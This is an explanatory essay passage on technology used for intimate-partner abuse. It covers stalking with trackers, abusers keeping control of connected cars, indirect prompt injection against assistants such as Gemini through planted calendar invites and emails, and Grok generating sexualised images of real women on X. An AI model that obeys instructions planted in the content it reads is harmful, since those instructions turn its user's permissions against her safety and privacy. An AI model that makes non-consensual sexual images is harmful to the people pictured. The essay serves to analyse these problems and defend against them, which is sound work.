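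The participants then looked for an AirTag in the boot of a car. Some couldn't tell whether the sound came from the tag or the phone, and many could barely hear it. The specification requires a loudness of 60 phon at 25 centimetres, about as loud as conversation. At two metres in the open, the sound would be about 18 decibels quieter, and the lining of a car boot would muffle it further. In *Stop Following Me!*, Turk and Hutchings (2024) also found problems with the availability, usability and effectiveness of anti-stalking features, and concluded that they needed great improvement.

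Clearer wording in tracker alerts would be the easiest improvement. An alert could state that somebody may be using the tag to follow the recipient, and suggest going to a public place before searching for it. Gerhardt and Fassl suspect that Apple and Google do not want to associate their products with stalking, but people can easily mistake a warning that leaves out the danger for an advertisement or a technical fault.

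### Cars that stay in someone else's name

A connected car sends its position to the manufacturer, which shows it in an app. eSafety notes that the app may also keep trip histories and send an alert when the car enters or leaves a chosen area. Someone with the app can often also unlock the doors, sound the horn, change the temperature or start the engine. A driver who has never installed the app may not know any of this. Adam Dodge, a former family lawyer who now trains people in digital safety, said that most victims he had talked to were "wholly unaware" that their cars were connected to an app.

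Christine Dowdall learned from her car's dashboard that her husband was tracking her, Hill (2023) reported in The New York Times. She had fled her home in Louisiana in September 2022 after a violent fight with him, and her Mercedes later began to display messages about a location service. One night, when she visited a male friend, her husband sent the friend a thumbs-up emoji. She repeatedly asked Mercedes to remove her husband's access. She had a restraining order, a court had given her sole use of the car, and she was making the payments. But the loan and title were in his name because he had the better credit score, so staff told her that he was the customer.

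The detective on the case contacted Mercedes more than a dozen times without success, and the company did not respond to a search warrant. Dowdall finally paid a mechanic $400 to disable the tracking, which also disabled the navigation and the emergency call button. The same detective had dealt with a woman whose husband kept turning on her Lexus in the garage at night, and she sold the car.

Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* describes a San Francisco woman's court case over her husband's access to their car. When the couple bought the Tesla in 2016, he made himself the account administrator, so she couldn't remove him without his password. She said that after they separated in 2018, she came back to the car to find the doors open, the suspension changed and charging switched off, and that she once found a baseball bat in the back that he had used to threaten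 her. She also accused him of using the car to find her new home. Tesla told her that it couldn't remove him while he was a co-owner. When a police sergeant asked for records of remote access, a manager replied that they were available for only seven days.

Her husband denied tracking or harassing her, and Hill notes that the app couldn't have done some of the things she described, such as playing songs while she drove. In 2022 Judge Curtis Karnow dismissed Tesla from the case. He wrote that both partners had a right to use the technology and that a "jilted partner might fabricate misuse charges". His concern was reasonable. Carmakers face the same problem as smart-home companies when two owners accuse each other, and acting on a false accusation could take access away from someone who needs the car.

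But sometimes a court has already decided whom to believe or who gets the car, so the carmaker doesn't have to. A family court had found the San Francisco woman credible and her husband less so, and Dowdall had a court order giving her the car. Carmakers could act on such orders, as Slupska and Tanczer suggest for smart locks. Tesla, however, also argued that the restraining order hadn't required it to do anything. Safety Net, a US project that advises survivors on technology, warns that a former owner's app can stay connected even after a court has awarded the car to someone else.

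In January 2024 the FCC, the US communications regulator, asked nine carmakers how they help survivors disconnect from abusers, and their public answers varied. According to techyes' *Fcc domestic abuse survivors connected cars proposed rule*, Toyota wrote that it would remove access to location and connected functions on request. Tesla did not directly address domestic abuse but said owners can restrict who sees the car's location. That option is little use when the abuser controls the account. Auto Innovators, the industry's US trade group, called the abuse unacceptable but argued that carmakers don't have the kind of shared phone contracts that an existing law lets survivors leave.

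The industry had already recognised the danger by 2021, when, Reuters reports, the same group opposed a California rule on access to personal data partly because an abuser might use it to get a driver's location. That was a reasonable worry, but a husband with the app could already see the car's location without filing a data request.

Cases have continued while lawmakers debate rules on access. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026) reported that a Sydney man had been convicted of 30 domestic violence offences after misusing access to his former partner's Tesla app. *I Am In Your Car. I Am In Your Maps* (Hughes, 2026) adds that he used parental controls meant to restrain young drivers. The conviction matters because the husband in the San Francisco case denied using the car's technology to track or harass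 his wife, and their lawsuit ended in a settlement.

The following month, a woman said that her ex-husband had tracked her and controlled her car through BMW's app. The dealership told her to buy a new car, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her* (2026). On 30 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026) covered a report in which researchers at UNSW in Sydney urged carmakers to deal with such misuse.

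General Motors told Reuters in 2023 that its OnStar system lets any driver hide the car's location, even if she is neither the owner nor the main user, and Rivian said it was working on something similar. A similar option from Mercedes would have hidden Dowdall's visits without requiring the company to decide whose car it was. A thief could also use it, so a company might let the police see the location of a car that its owner has reported stolen. Hiding the location wouldn't by itself stop a former partner from starting the engine at night.

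## Messages that make an AI assistant act against its owner

In **indirect prompt injection**, someone puts instructions into content that an AI assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a former partner who can no longer log in to a woman's cameras and car may still know her email address. If she uses an AI assistant that reads her mail and calendar, he can send her a message containing instructions, and the assistant may carry them out.

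Researchers have used messages sent to their own accounts to make an AI assistant insult, film and locate its user. Criminals have begun to try this method for money. There does not seem to be a published case of anyone using it to harass a real person.

### Why an assistant confuses a message with a request

Assistants such as Google's Gemini run on a large language model, software that predicts what should come next in a text. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant what is on her calendar this week. The assistant fetches her calendar and gives the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, her question and the title of every event. Other people wrote some of those titles, because whoever invites her to a meeting chooses its title.

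The model has learned to follow instructions that appear in the text it processes. Developers can mark which words came from the user and train the model to give them priority, but this is learned behavior and can fail. An ordinary calendar program is safer in this respect because it displays an event's title but cannot follow instructions written in it.

Ignoring every instruction in a message wouldn't work either, because Nadia may well want the assistant to confirm an appointment when her dentist emails to ask, or move a meeting when a colleague requests it. So the model has to judge which requests she would approve of, and a hostile sender can write text that misleads it.

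A chatbot that can only answer questions can at worst give a false or nasty answer. An assistant with tools, meaning connections to other software, can also send mail, start a video call or turn on the heating. Through the assistant, the sender of a malicious message can use every permission Nadia has given it. *CoDeL* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that researchers have demonstrated such attacks through every channel these systems read, including web pages and screenshots.

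### The Gemini study

The best-known demonstration is *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), which assumes an attacker with a laptop, the user's email address and no special knowledge of AI. Its example attackers include a boss or spouse who wants to know where the user is, an obsessive fan who wants live video, and a burglar who wants a window open. The attacker sends an invitation, an email or a shared document. The attack works only if the user then asks Gemini about that item or about her day, as many people do several times daily.

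Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Allowing only known senders keeps out strangers, but a spouse, a boss or an ex has usually written before and may count as known. Google also warns that this setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which is awkward for a woman who doesn't want her former partner to know she deleted him.

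The researchers attacked only their own accounts and filmed the results. This table shows the outcomes closest to harassment, with the researchers' risk ratings for each before and after their proposed defences.

| What happened | Risk without the defences | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant announced a false medical result, then abuse and a death wish | High | Low |
| The phone joined a video call and filmed the user | Critical | Medium |
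| The phone gave away the user's rough location | High | Low |
| The boiler or the lights came on | High | Low |
| The windows opened | Critical | Medium |
| An event disappeared from the calendar | Medium | Very low |

The attacks that opened other apps, including the video call and the location attack, worked only on Android phones. The location came from the phone's internet connection, which typically reveals a town or neighbourhood rather than an address. Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios but did not demonstrate all of them. They did not demonstrate planting false information in the assistant's memory, because another researcher had already done so, and they describe a self-spreading email only as something attackers could build.

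### What the risk ratings measure

Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard from car security and rated each threat by its impact and its likelihood. They based impact on the worst harm to the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 was the most convenient for the attacker.

| | Without defences | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
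| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed beforehand | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| What the user has to do | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 ("very likely") | 1.17 ("unlikely") |

They concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their list has ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The difference is probably because their table lists the video call twice, once for an invitation and once for an email, and 11 out of 15 is 73%.

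"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to carry out, not that it happens often. How often it happens also depends on how many people want to do it.

With the proposed defences, the researchers rated no threat above medium. They based the lower ratings on the assumption that an attacker would now need doctorate-level knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors and several months. They did not attack Gemini again to test Google's fixes. The result is also close to the threshold for "moderately likely", which is an average of 1.2. If the attacker could prepare in under a month, the average would be 1.33, and all six threats that had dropped to medium would be high again.

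The impact scores suit a typical user better than someone hiding from a violent partner. Nassi and colleagues rate the exposure of a rough location as moderate, which is fair for most people. But a woman who has fled to another city may need to keep even the name of that city secret.

### Is it really "exceedingly rare"?

The researchers told Google in February 2025, and it asked for 90 days to respond. Its statement, printed in their paper, lists three main changes. Gemini now asks for approval before more kinds of risky action, including controlling devices, and Google improved its detection of suspicious links and added a filter for malicious instructions. Google says it reran the researchers' attacks, with many variations, and that the defences held. That may well be accurate, but Google was testing its own product. Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although one of them switched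 on a boiler in a Tel Aviv flat.

Andy Wen, who manages security products at Google, told Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws. He described real prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare" and hoped everyday users would eventually not have to worry much about them. Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for invitations. They replied that the calendar setting would not have prevented the attacks that used an email subject or a document title.

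Ben Nassi responded to the claim that such attacks are rare by arguing that exposure to them is growing. He told Wired that companies are building language models into their products faster than they are securing them, and that cars and humanoid robots will be next, where a failure may threaten safety as well as privacy. In the paper, he and his colleagues also warn that if an assistant processes messages as they arrive, for example to summarise notifications, an attacker would not have to wait for the user to ask it anything. Wen's and Nassi's claims don't really conflict, because Wen was describing the attacks of 2025 and Nassi was describing what assistants would soon be able to do.

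Wen's description is now dated, though. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. Two months later, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud that another company, Sublime Security, spotted on 22 October. The emails contained fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, and hidden text for any assistant that might read them.

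All of these senders wanted money. For harassment, the public evidence still consists of demonstrations, and OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, describes the Gemini case as one. A likely reason is that harassers have easier methods, above all the account access that dominated the German survey. A man who knows a woman's password doesn't need to trick her assistant, and he can insult her in an ordinary email.

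Some cases may have gone unrecognised. If Nadia's lights went off one evening, she would probably suspect a fault. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that this kind of harassment never happens, but better evidence that it isn't common, since security companies now look for hidden instructions in email and have found some used for fraud.

### Filtering messages and training the model

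A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely incoming text is to contain instructions meant for the assistant. If the likelihood is high, the classifier blocks the text from reaching the assistant. Classifiers are good at recognising attacks that resemble the ones their developers collected, so attackers rewrite their messages.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who adapts in this way. A classifier called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, found that classifiers built to catch harmful chat did poorly on instructions planted in the material an assistant works with.

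Harassment is especially hard to filter because the instruction may be ordinary. For example, a harmless request from the assistant's owner to turn off the heating becomes abusive when it comes from someone harassing them. A classifier can't distinguish these cases from the text alone, so it also needs reliable information about who wrote the message.

Developers also train the model itself to resist such messages. Earlier training used a handful of attack templates, and the models often failed against other attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a simulated attacker invents the training examples and is rewarded for variety. In tests with six kinds of adaptive attack, an average of 2.92% of attacks succeeded against one model and 3.75% against another, and no kind had a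 success rate as high as 10%.

OpenAI has published similar figures for its GPT-5.6 models in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for indirect attacks, depending on the model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against one of the models, Sol. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap suggests that hostile text inside an email is still much harder to resist than a hostile user. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection. Such progress seems to take deliberate work, since INFUSE found that greater capability alone did not make models robust.

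A success rate below 4% sounds reassuring until the sender tries again. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, the odds would rise like this:

| Messages sent | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 50 | 85% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a message that fails once will often fail again. OpenAI's test attacks are also probably better than what a jealous ex would write. But harassers are often persistent and can easily send another email.

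*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment with a much more encouraging result. Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the assistant never revealed the secret. If the emails had been comparable, independent attempts, the true success rate would probably be below 1 in 2,000. But VentureBeat reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, persistent attackers got past Opus 4.6's defences more than half the time.

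Feedback to the attacker may explain part of the difference. Irarrázaval had told his assistant not to reply to emails, so most senders could not see which attempts had come close, whereas attackers in laboratory tests usually can. A harasser in another city would be in the same position as Irarrázaval's senders, but one standing across the street from Nadia's flat could see whether the lights went off. Irarrázaval's assistant also had an easier job than most, because it had to protect one named file, while Nadia's has to work out which of a hundred everyday actions an email is allowed to trigger.

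Irarrázaval's only special protection was a short set of rules in the assistant's standing instructions. INFUSE found such warnings to be the most effective single defence it tested, though their effect on the assistant's ordinary work varied by model.

### Asking the user first

If an assistant has to ask before it acts, Nadia can refuse when it proposes to open the windows in January. Confirmation is most useful for actions like this, which are rare and obviously wrong. It is less useful for things she does every day. She would soon approve requests without reading them, as with monthly renewals of location sharing, or assume that an odd one was related to what she had just asked for.

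Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks it is unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions, VentureBeat reports. This is a serious objection to relying on users to confirm an assistant's actions, because they have to spot an attack that the filter and the model have both missed.

Confirmation also doesn't protect users from abusive language. When a user asks the assistant to read out their calendar, it has no reason to ask for approval before reading an insult in one of the entries. Requests for approval can also become a nuisance if a harasser sends forty invitations and each one triggers a request.

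Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, but they gave it no credit in their ratings because it relies on the user to stop the attack. They also want assistants to report what they have done and offer to reverse it, which would work for the boiler but not for video that somebody has already watched.

Failed attempts are also a problem if the user never learns about them. In INFUSE, models rarely refused a planted instruction openly. If an assistant silently ignores a hostile invitation, it protects Nadia for the moment, but she might want to know that someone is trying to get into her home.

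Google combines several of these defences, an approach Wen calls "multilayered". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter misses one hostile message in 4, the model follows one in 25 of those, and the user approves one in 5 of the resulting requests. If these failures were unrelated, one hostile message in 500 would succeed (4 × 25 × 5). They probably aren't unrelated, because a message that looks like a normal request is more likely to get past the filter, the model and a tired user.

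### Giving the assistant fewer tools

An assistant can't open a window it isn't connected to, so Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off every permission they don't need. But they don't want safety to depend on this. Most people can't foresee what a permission makes possible, and a feature that is safe only when switched off is of little use.

Developers can also restrict how tools work together. Gemini did this in early 2025. It used separate agents, small specialised assistants, for the calendar and the home, and only a central model could start them. The calendar agent could not control the boiler. But it had to report what was in the calendar, including text that an outsider had written, and the central model could then act on that text.

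A stricter rule would require the user's approval before the assistant starts any other tool after reading outside content. This would have protected the boiler, but it would also interfere with useful errands, such as checking an email for when Nadia's flight lands and warming the flat an hour before. She would have to approve the heating, which brings back all the weaknesses of confirmation.

Software can sometimes detect whether the user or the message caused an action. One method is to run the task twice, with and without the outside text, and, if the results differ, ask the user. The flight errand would trigger a false alarm, because the heating time depends on the email. MELON, a defence that CoDeL describes, hides the user's request on the second run instead. If the assistant still tries to turn on the heating, the instruction probably came from the message. The flight email would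 pass this check, since it contains a landing time and no mention of heating. Both methods run the assistant twice, which makes it slower and more expensive.

### Keeping messages from choosing actions

The most promising approach limits what the assistant can do if a message fools the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual starting point. The system treats the developer's instructions and the user's direct messages as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including emails, web pages, files and the assistant's own stored memories. It enforces its rules outside the model, so an attacker can't switch them off by persuading the model.

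In one version of this design, the assistant makes its plan before it reads any messages. If Nadia asks what she has on Thursday, the plan is to fetch Thursday's events and show them to her. A separate program allows only those two steps. If an event title led the model to try to open the windows, the program would block it because that step isn't in the plan.

AutoDojo found that several defences failed against adaptive attacks, but some, especially designs that restrict the whole system and not just the model, still protected the user. Attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague. If Nadia tells her assistant to deal with her email, no program can list the right steps in advance, because they depend on what the emails ask for. This limit is hard to accept because companies sell assistants partly on the promise that people can be vague.

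These designs are better at preventing unwanted actions than at shielding the user from abusive words. If Tom sends Nadia an invitation for Thursday with an abusive title, the assistant would still read the title out with the rest of that day's calendar. A simple improvement would be for the assistant to say first that the invitation is from Tom. Nadia could then stop listening before the title, and the insult would be no worse than one in an ordinary email.

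These designs also can't tell who the user is. They trust the user's direct input, although the paper on out-of-band defences acknowledges that this can be a mistake. Someone who is signed in to Nadia's account, or standing next to the speaker in her kitchen, can give the assistant instructions directly instead of hiding them in an invitation.

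## Chatbots on shared platforms and shared accounts

A man who is signed in to a woman's chatbot account can read what she has told it and change how it answers her. On a social network with a built-in chatbot, a stranger can ask the chatbot to edit a photograph she has posted, without needing her login. Researchers estimate that Grok posted millions of sexualised images on X in under two weeks, while there seem to be few documented cases of people misusing someone else's private chatbot account.

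### How Grok came to undress people in its replies

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Since December 2024 it has also been part of X, Musk's social network. Members can mention Grok under anybody's post, and it answers publicly in the same thread. Most people use it for ordinary things, such as checking whether a post is true.

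In late December 2025 (29 December, according to The Independent), X added a feature that let members alter real photos. A man could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result in the thread under her photo. Members quickly found that Grok would alter photos to undress people or put them in sexual positions.

Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, took legal action against xAI in January after explicit fakes of her appeared on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued too. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes that abusers made sexual images of one of them from yearbook and homecoming photos, which is abuse a girl can't prevent by being careful about what she posts.

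When a man asks Grok to make a fake image from a woman's photograph, Grok treats him as its user. But the woman is often an X user too, and X's own chatbot is posting the fake image in her replies, so the company is serving one user in a way that harms another.

Fake nudes existed before Grok, but they took more work. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe four steps that a single public reply on X replaced: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else.

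### How many images there were

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. With help from AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives these counts.

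With a sample of 20,000, chance could shift the estimated total by only about 30,000 images either way, while a different definition of "sexualised" could shift it much further.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH also didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't tell altered photos of real women from pictures of invented ones, and the 3 million is therefore not a count of victims. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which CCDH scaled up to about 23,000. With only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

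*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) estimates that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

A third group, AI Forensics, looked at who was asking Grok for images. For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), it collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men. Of all mentions of Grok, 95% were replies to somebody else's post. That figure includes harmless replies, but it shows how often members used Grok on other people's posts.

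### What the restrictions changed

X limited the feature to paying members on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it added technical limits meant to stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics checked again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Most of that drop must have come before the 14 January limits could have much effect, so the paywall or some unannounced change probably caused it. But Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures than Grok did on X. A man who was refused on X could use the website or app to make the picture and then post it himself, which takes longer but isn't hard.

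Fontana and colleagues studied what was still getting through a month later. X refused their request for data under a European law that gives researchers access, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of those, the person asking claimed to be the person pictured.

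| Study | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images, real or invented people | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations where Grok sexualised a real person on request | 2.94% to 3.05% |

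Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and have no figures from before the restrictions, so the drop from 65% to 3% can't be read as a fall in abuse. Their result does show that Grok was still doing this regularly, on a public page, weeks after X announced technical limits to prevent it.

The 1,526 requests in the sample came from 839 accounts, and the nine busiest accounts made a fifth of them, or about 34 each. Suspending those nine would have removed that share of the abuse, at least until their owners opened new accounts. About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter appeared to be private individuals. The second figure is rough because the software identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

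### The product choices that mattered

Much of the harm came from posting the edited pictures as public replies. A woman may never see a fake made with a private tool. On X, she could find it under her own photograph, where her friends, her employer and anyone else reading the thread could see it too. X could have sent edited pictures of people privately to whoever requested them. That person could still have posted them, but only under their own name.

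Grok also edited pictures without permission from the people in them. In January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI. One of their demands, listed in the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children*, was that X let users control whether Grok can edit their content. The default setting would matter a great deal, since most people never change settings and many victims would learn about this one too late. Even a default that blocked edits wouldn't protect someone whose ex saves her photo and uploads it again, or someone who isn't on X.

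So Grok also has to refuse harmful requests. This is harder than blocking a list of words, because a request can look harmless until one sees the photograph and the earlier edits in the conversation. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole exchange, including the finished picture, before the picture appears in public.

A strict check would refuse some innocent requests. Suppose that 3,000 of every 100,000 image requests are abusive, and that a check catches 95% of those but also refuses 5% of the rest. It would stop 2,850 abusive images and 4,850 harmless ones. A robotaxi that misjudged threats this often could kill somebody, but a wrongly refused image request only leaves someone without an edited picture, so X can reasonably use a strict check.

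Understaffing may have been part of the problem. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Who should answer for the images

The company blames the people who made the requests. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it said they had broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. Blaming the requesters is partly fair, because people who ask for such pictures know what they are doing, and some will get around any safeguard.

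Oregon and Virginia, which sued on 23 November 2026, reply that Grok had few safeguards to circumvent. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Both states rely on consumer protection law, so the outcome will depend largely on what the companies promised about safety. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The courts have not yet ruled.

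Punishing the people who make these requests is fair but slow, because there are many of them, and they are often anonymous and in other countries. The maker can change what Grok does for all of them at once. This is a strong reason to give the maker the main duty, without excusing the people who ask.

The platform has a separate responsibility, because it spreads the pictures and can take them down. X and xAI have the same owner, but it matters to regulators which of them is at fault. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but doesn't cover some chatbots that people use on their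 own.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update, on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to focus on illegal content, after X fixed a separate problem with children's access to pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked in the UK.

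The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X had filed three risk reports and had not assessed Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it.

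Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that companies can't offer an image generator in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards. This puts the duty on the maker, and British law seems weakest on makers' duties. Enforcement may be patchy at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce the old ones.

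### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a real photograph or a convincing AI fake. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirements.

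The removal duty came too late for the winter's victims, but it should help people in the same position now. Reporting an image to X had often achieved little. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which, after three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity but had quickly removed images reported for breach of copyright.

The Act doesn't cover many of the pictures that CCDH counted. It defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake of a woman in a bikini will usually fall outside it, even if she finds it humiliating. It also doesn't punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it to himself. On X, Grok's account posted the picture, so a man who asked for one might argue that he hadn't published anything, and a court may have to decide whether he had.

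Forty-eight hours is also a long time on a social network, and the period begins only when the victim finds the picture and reports it. A shorter deadline would leave less time to catch false requests, which harassers can file to get a woman's own photographs removed.

### When someone else can open the account

A private chatbot account can reveal more than a public profile, because people ask chatbots about things they haven't told anyone. Suppose Tom, Nadia's former partner in the earlier examples, still knows her password.

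| Part of the account | What Tom can learn | What he can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Her questions, word for word | He can delete conversations or add to them |
| Stored memory | Facts the chatbot has kept about her | He can remove facts or add false ones |
| Custom instructions | How she has described herself and her wishes | He can alter the tone and slant of later answers |

The chat history is the most obvious danger. If Nadia has asked about tenancy law, bus times and schools in another city, Tom can work out that she plans to leave and where she is going. He can search the history or ask the chatbot for a summary instead of reading months of conversations.

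Stored memory is the set of details a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. Nadia may delete a chat about her new flat, but details about the flat can stay in memory. If Tom shares her login, he might learn about it by accident, for example by asking for restaurant ideas and getting suggestions near an address he doesn't know.

Custom instructions are standing requests that apply to every new conversation. Most people write them once and forget them, so Nadia might not notice a change for months. Tom could use them to make the chatbot discourage her or take his side when she asks about the relationship. He can also type a false memory directly into her account, while someone without her password could try to plant one through hidden instructions in a message.

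This argument is based mostly on what the features do. It is plausible because counsellors in the German survey reported account access most often, and a partner who reads a woman's email has little reason not to read her chatbot conversations too. Such cases would also be hard to find in existing figures because they would probably be recorded as ordinary account access.

### What the privacy settings protect

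A list of active sessions shows which devices are signed in. It would show Tom's laptop, but not Tom's use of Nadia's phone. Sign-in alerts have the same limit, and they are useless if they go to an email account he also reads.

Temporary chats stay out of the history and don't add to the stored memory, but they don't remove anything already stored. They are the best protection for a single sensitive question, though the company may keep a copy for a while and anyone beside Nadia can still read the screen. If Tom checks the account every day, a sudden gap in the history may make him suspicious, so she may be safer asking on a device and account he has never touched.

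Companies could put chat history and memory behind a separate passcode. This would keep out a partner who borrows an unlocked phone and give people who share a subscription some privacy from each other. It wouldn't help a woman whose partner demands the passcode. A notice whenever someone edits the custom instructions would be easy to add and useful, as long as it appears inside the chat, where the person who made the edit can't delete it before the other user sees it.

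### People who are meant to see something

Some features, such as group chats, are designed to let several people talk to each other and a chatbot in one conversation. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it kept each member's personal memory out of them. This protection is important because otherwise one member could ask the chatbot about another in front of their friends and get an answer based on that person's private conversations.

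The problem with Grok can still occur on a small scale in group chats, if one member asks the chatbot to mock another or alter her picture. The harassment may be worse there because the victim knows everyone in the group. A chatbot in a group should treat everyone present as its user and refuse such requests about any of them, even if it would grant the same requests about a fictional character.

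Parents have a stronger claim to some access. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link to a teenager's account and set limits on it. The parent can't normally read the conversations but may get an alert if the teenager seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. This is a reasonable compromise for most families, but it fails when the parent is the reason for the distress, since an abusive parent could learn from an alert that the child has been talking. OpenAI said at launch that a small team of specially trained people would review each flagged situation before contacting the parents. Reviewers may catch some of these cases, but only if the teenager has told the chatbot what is happening at home.

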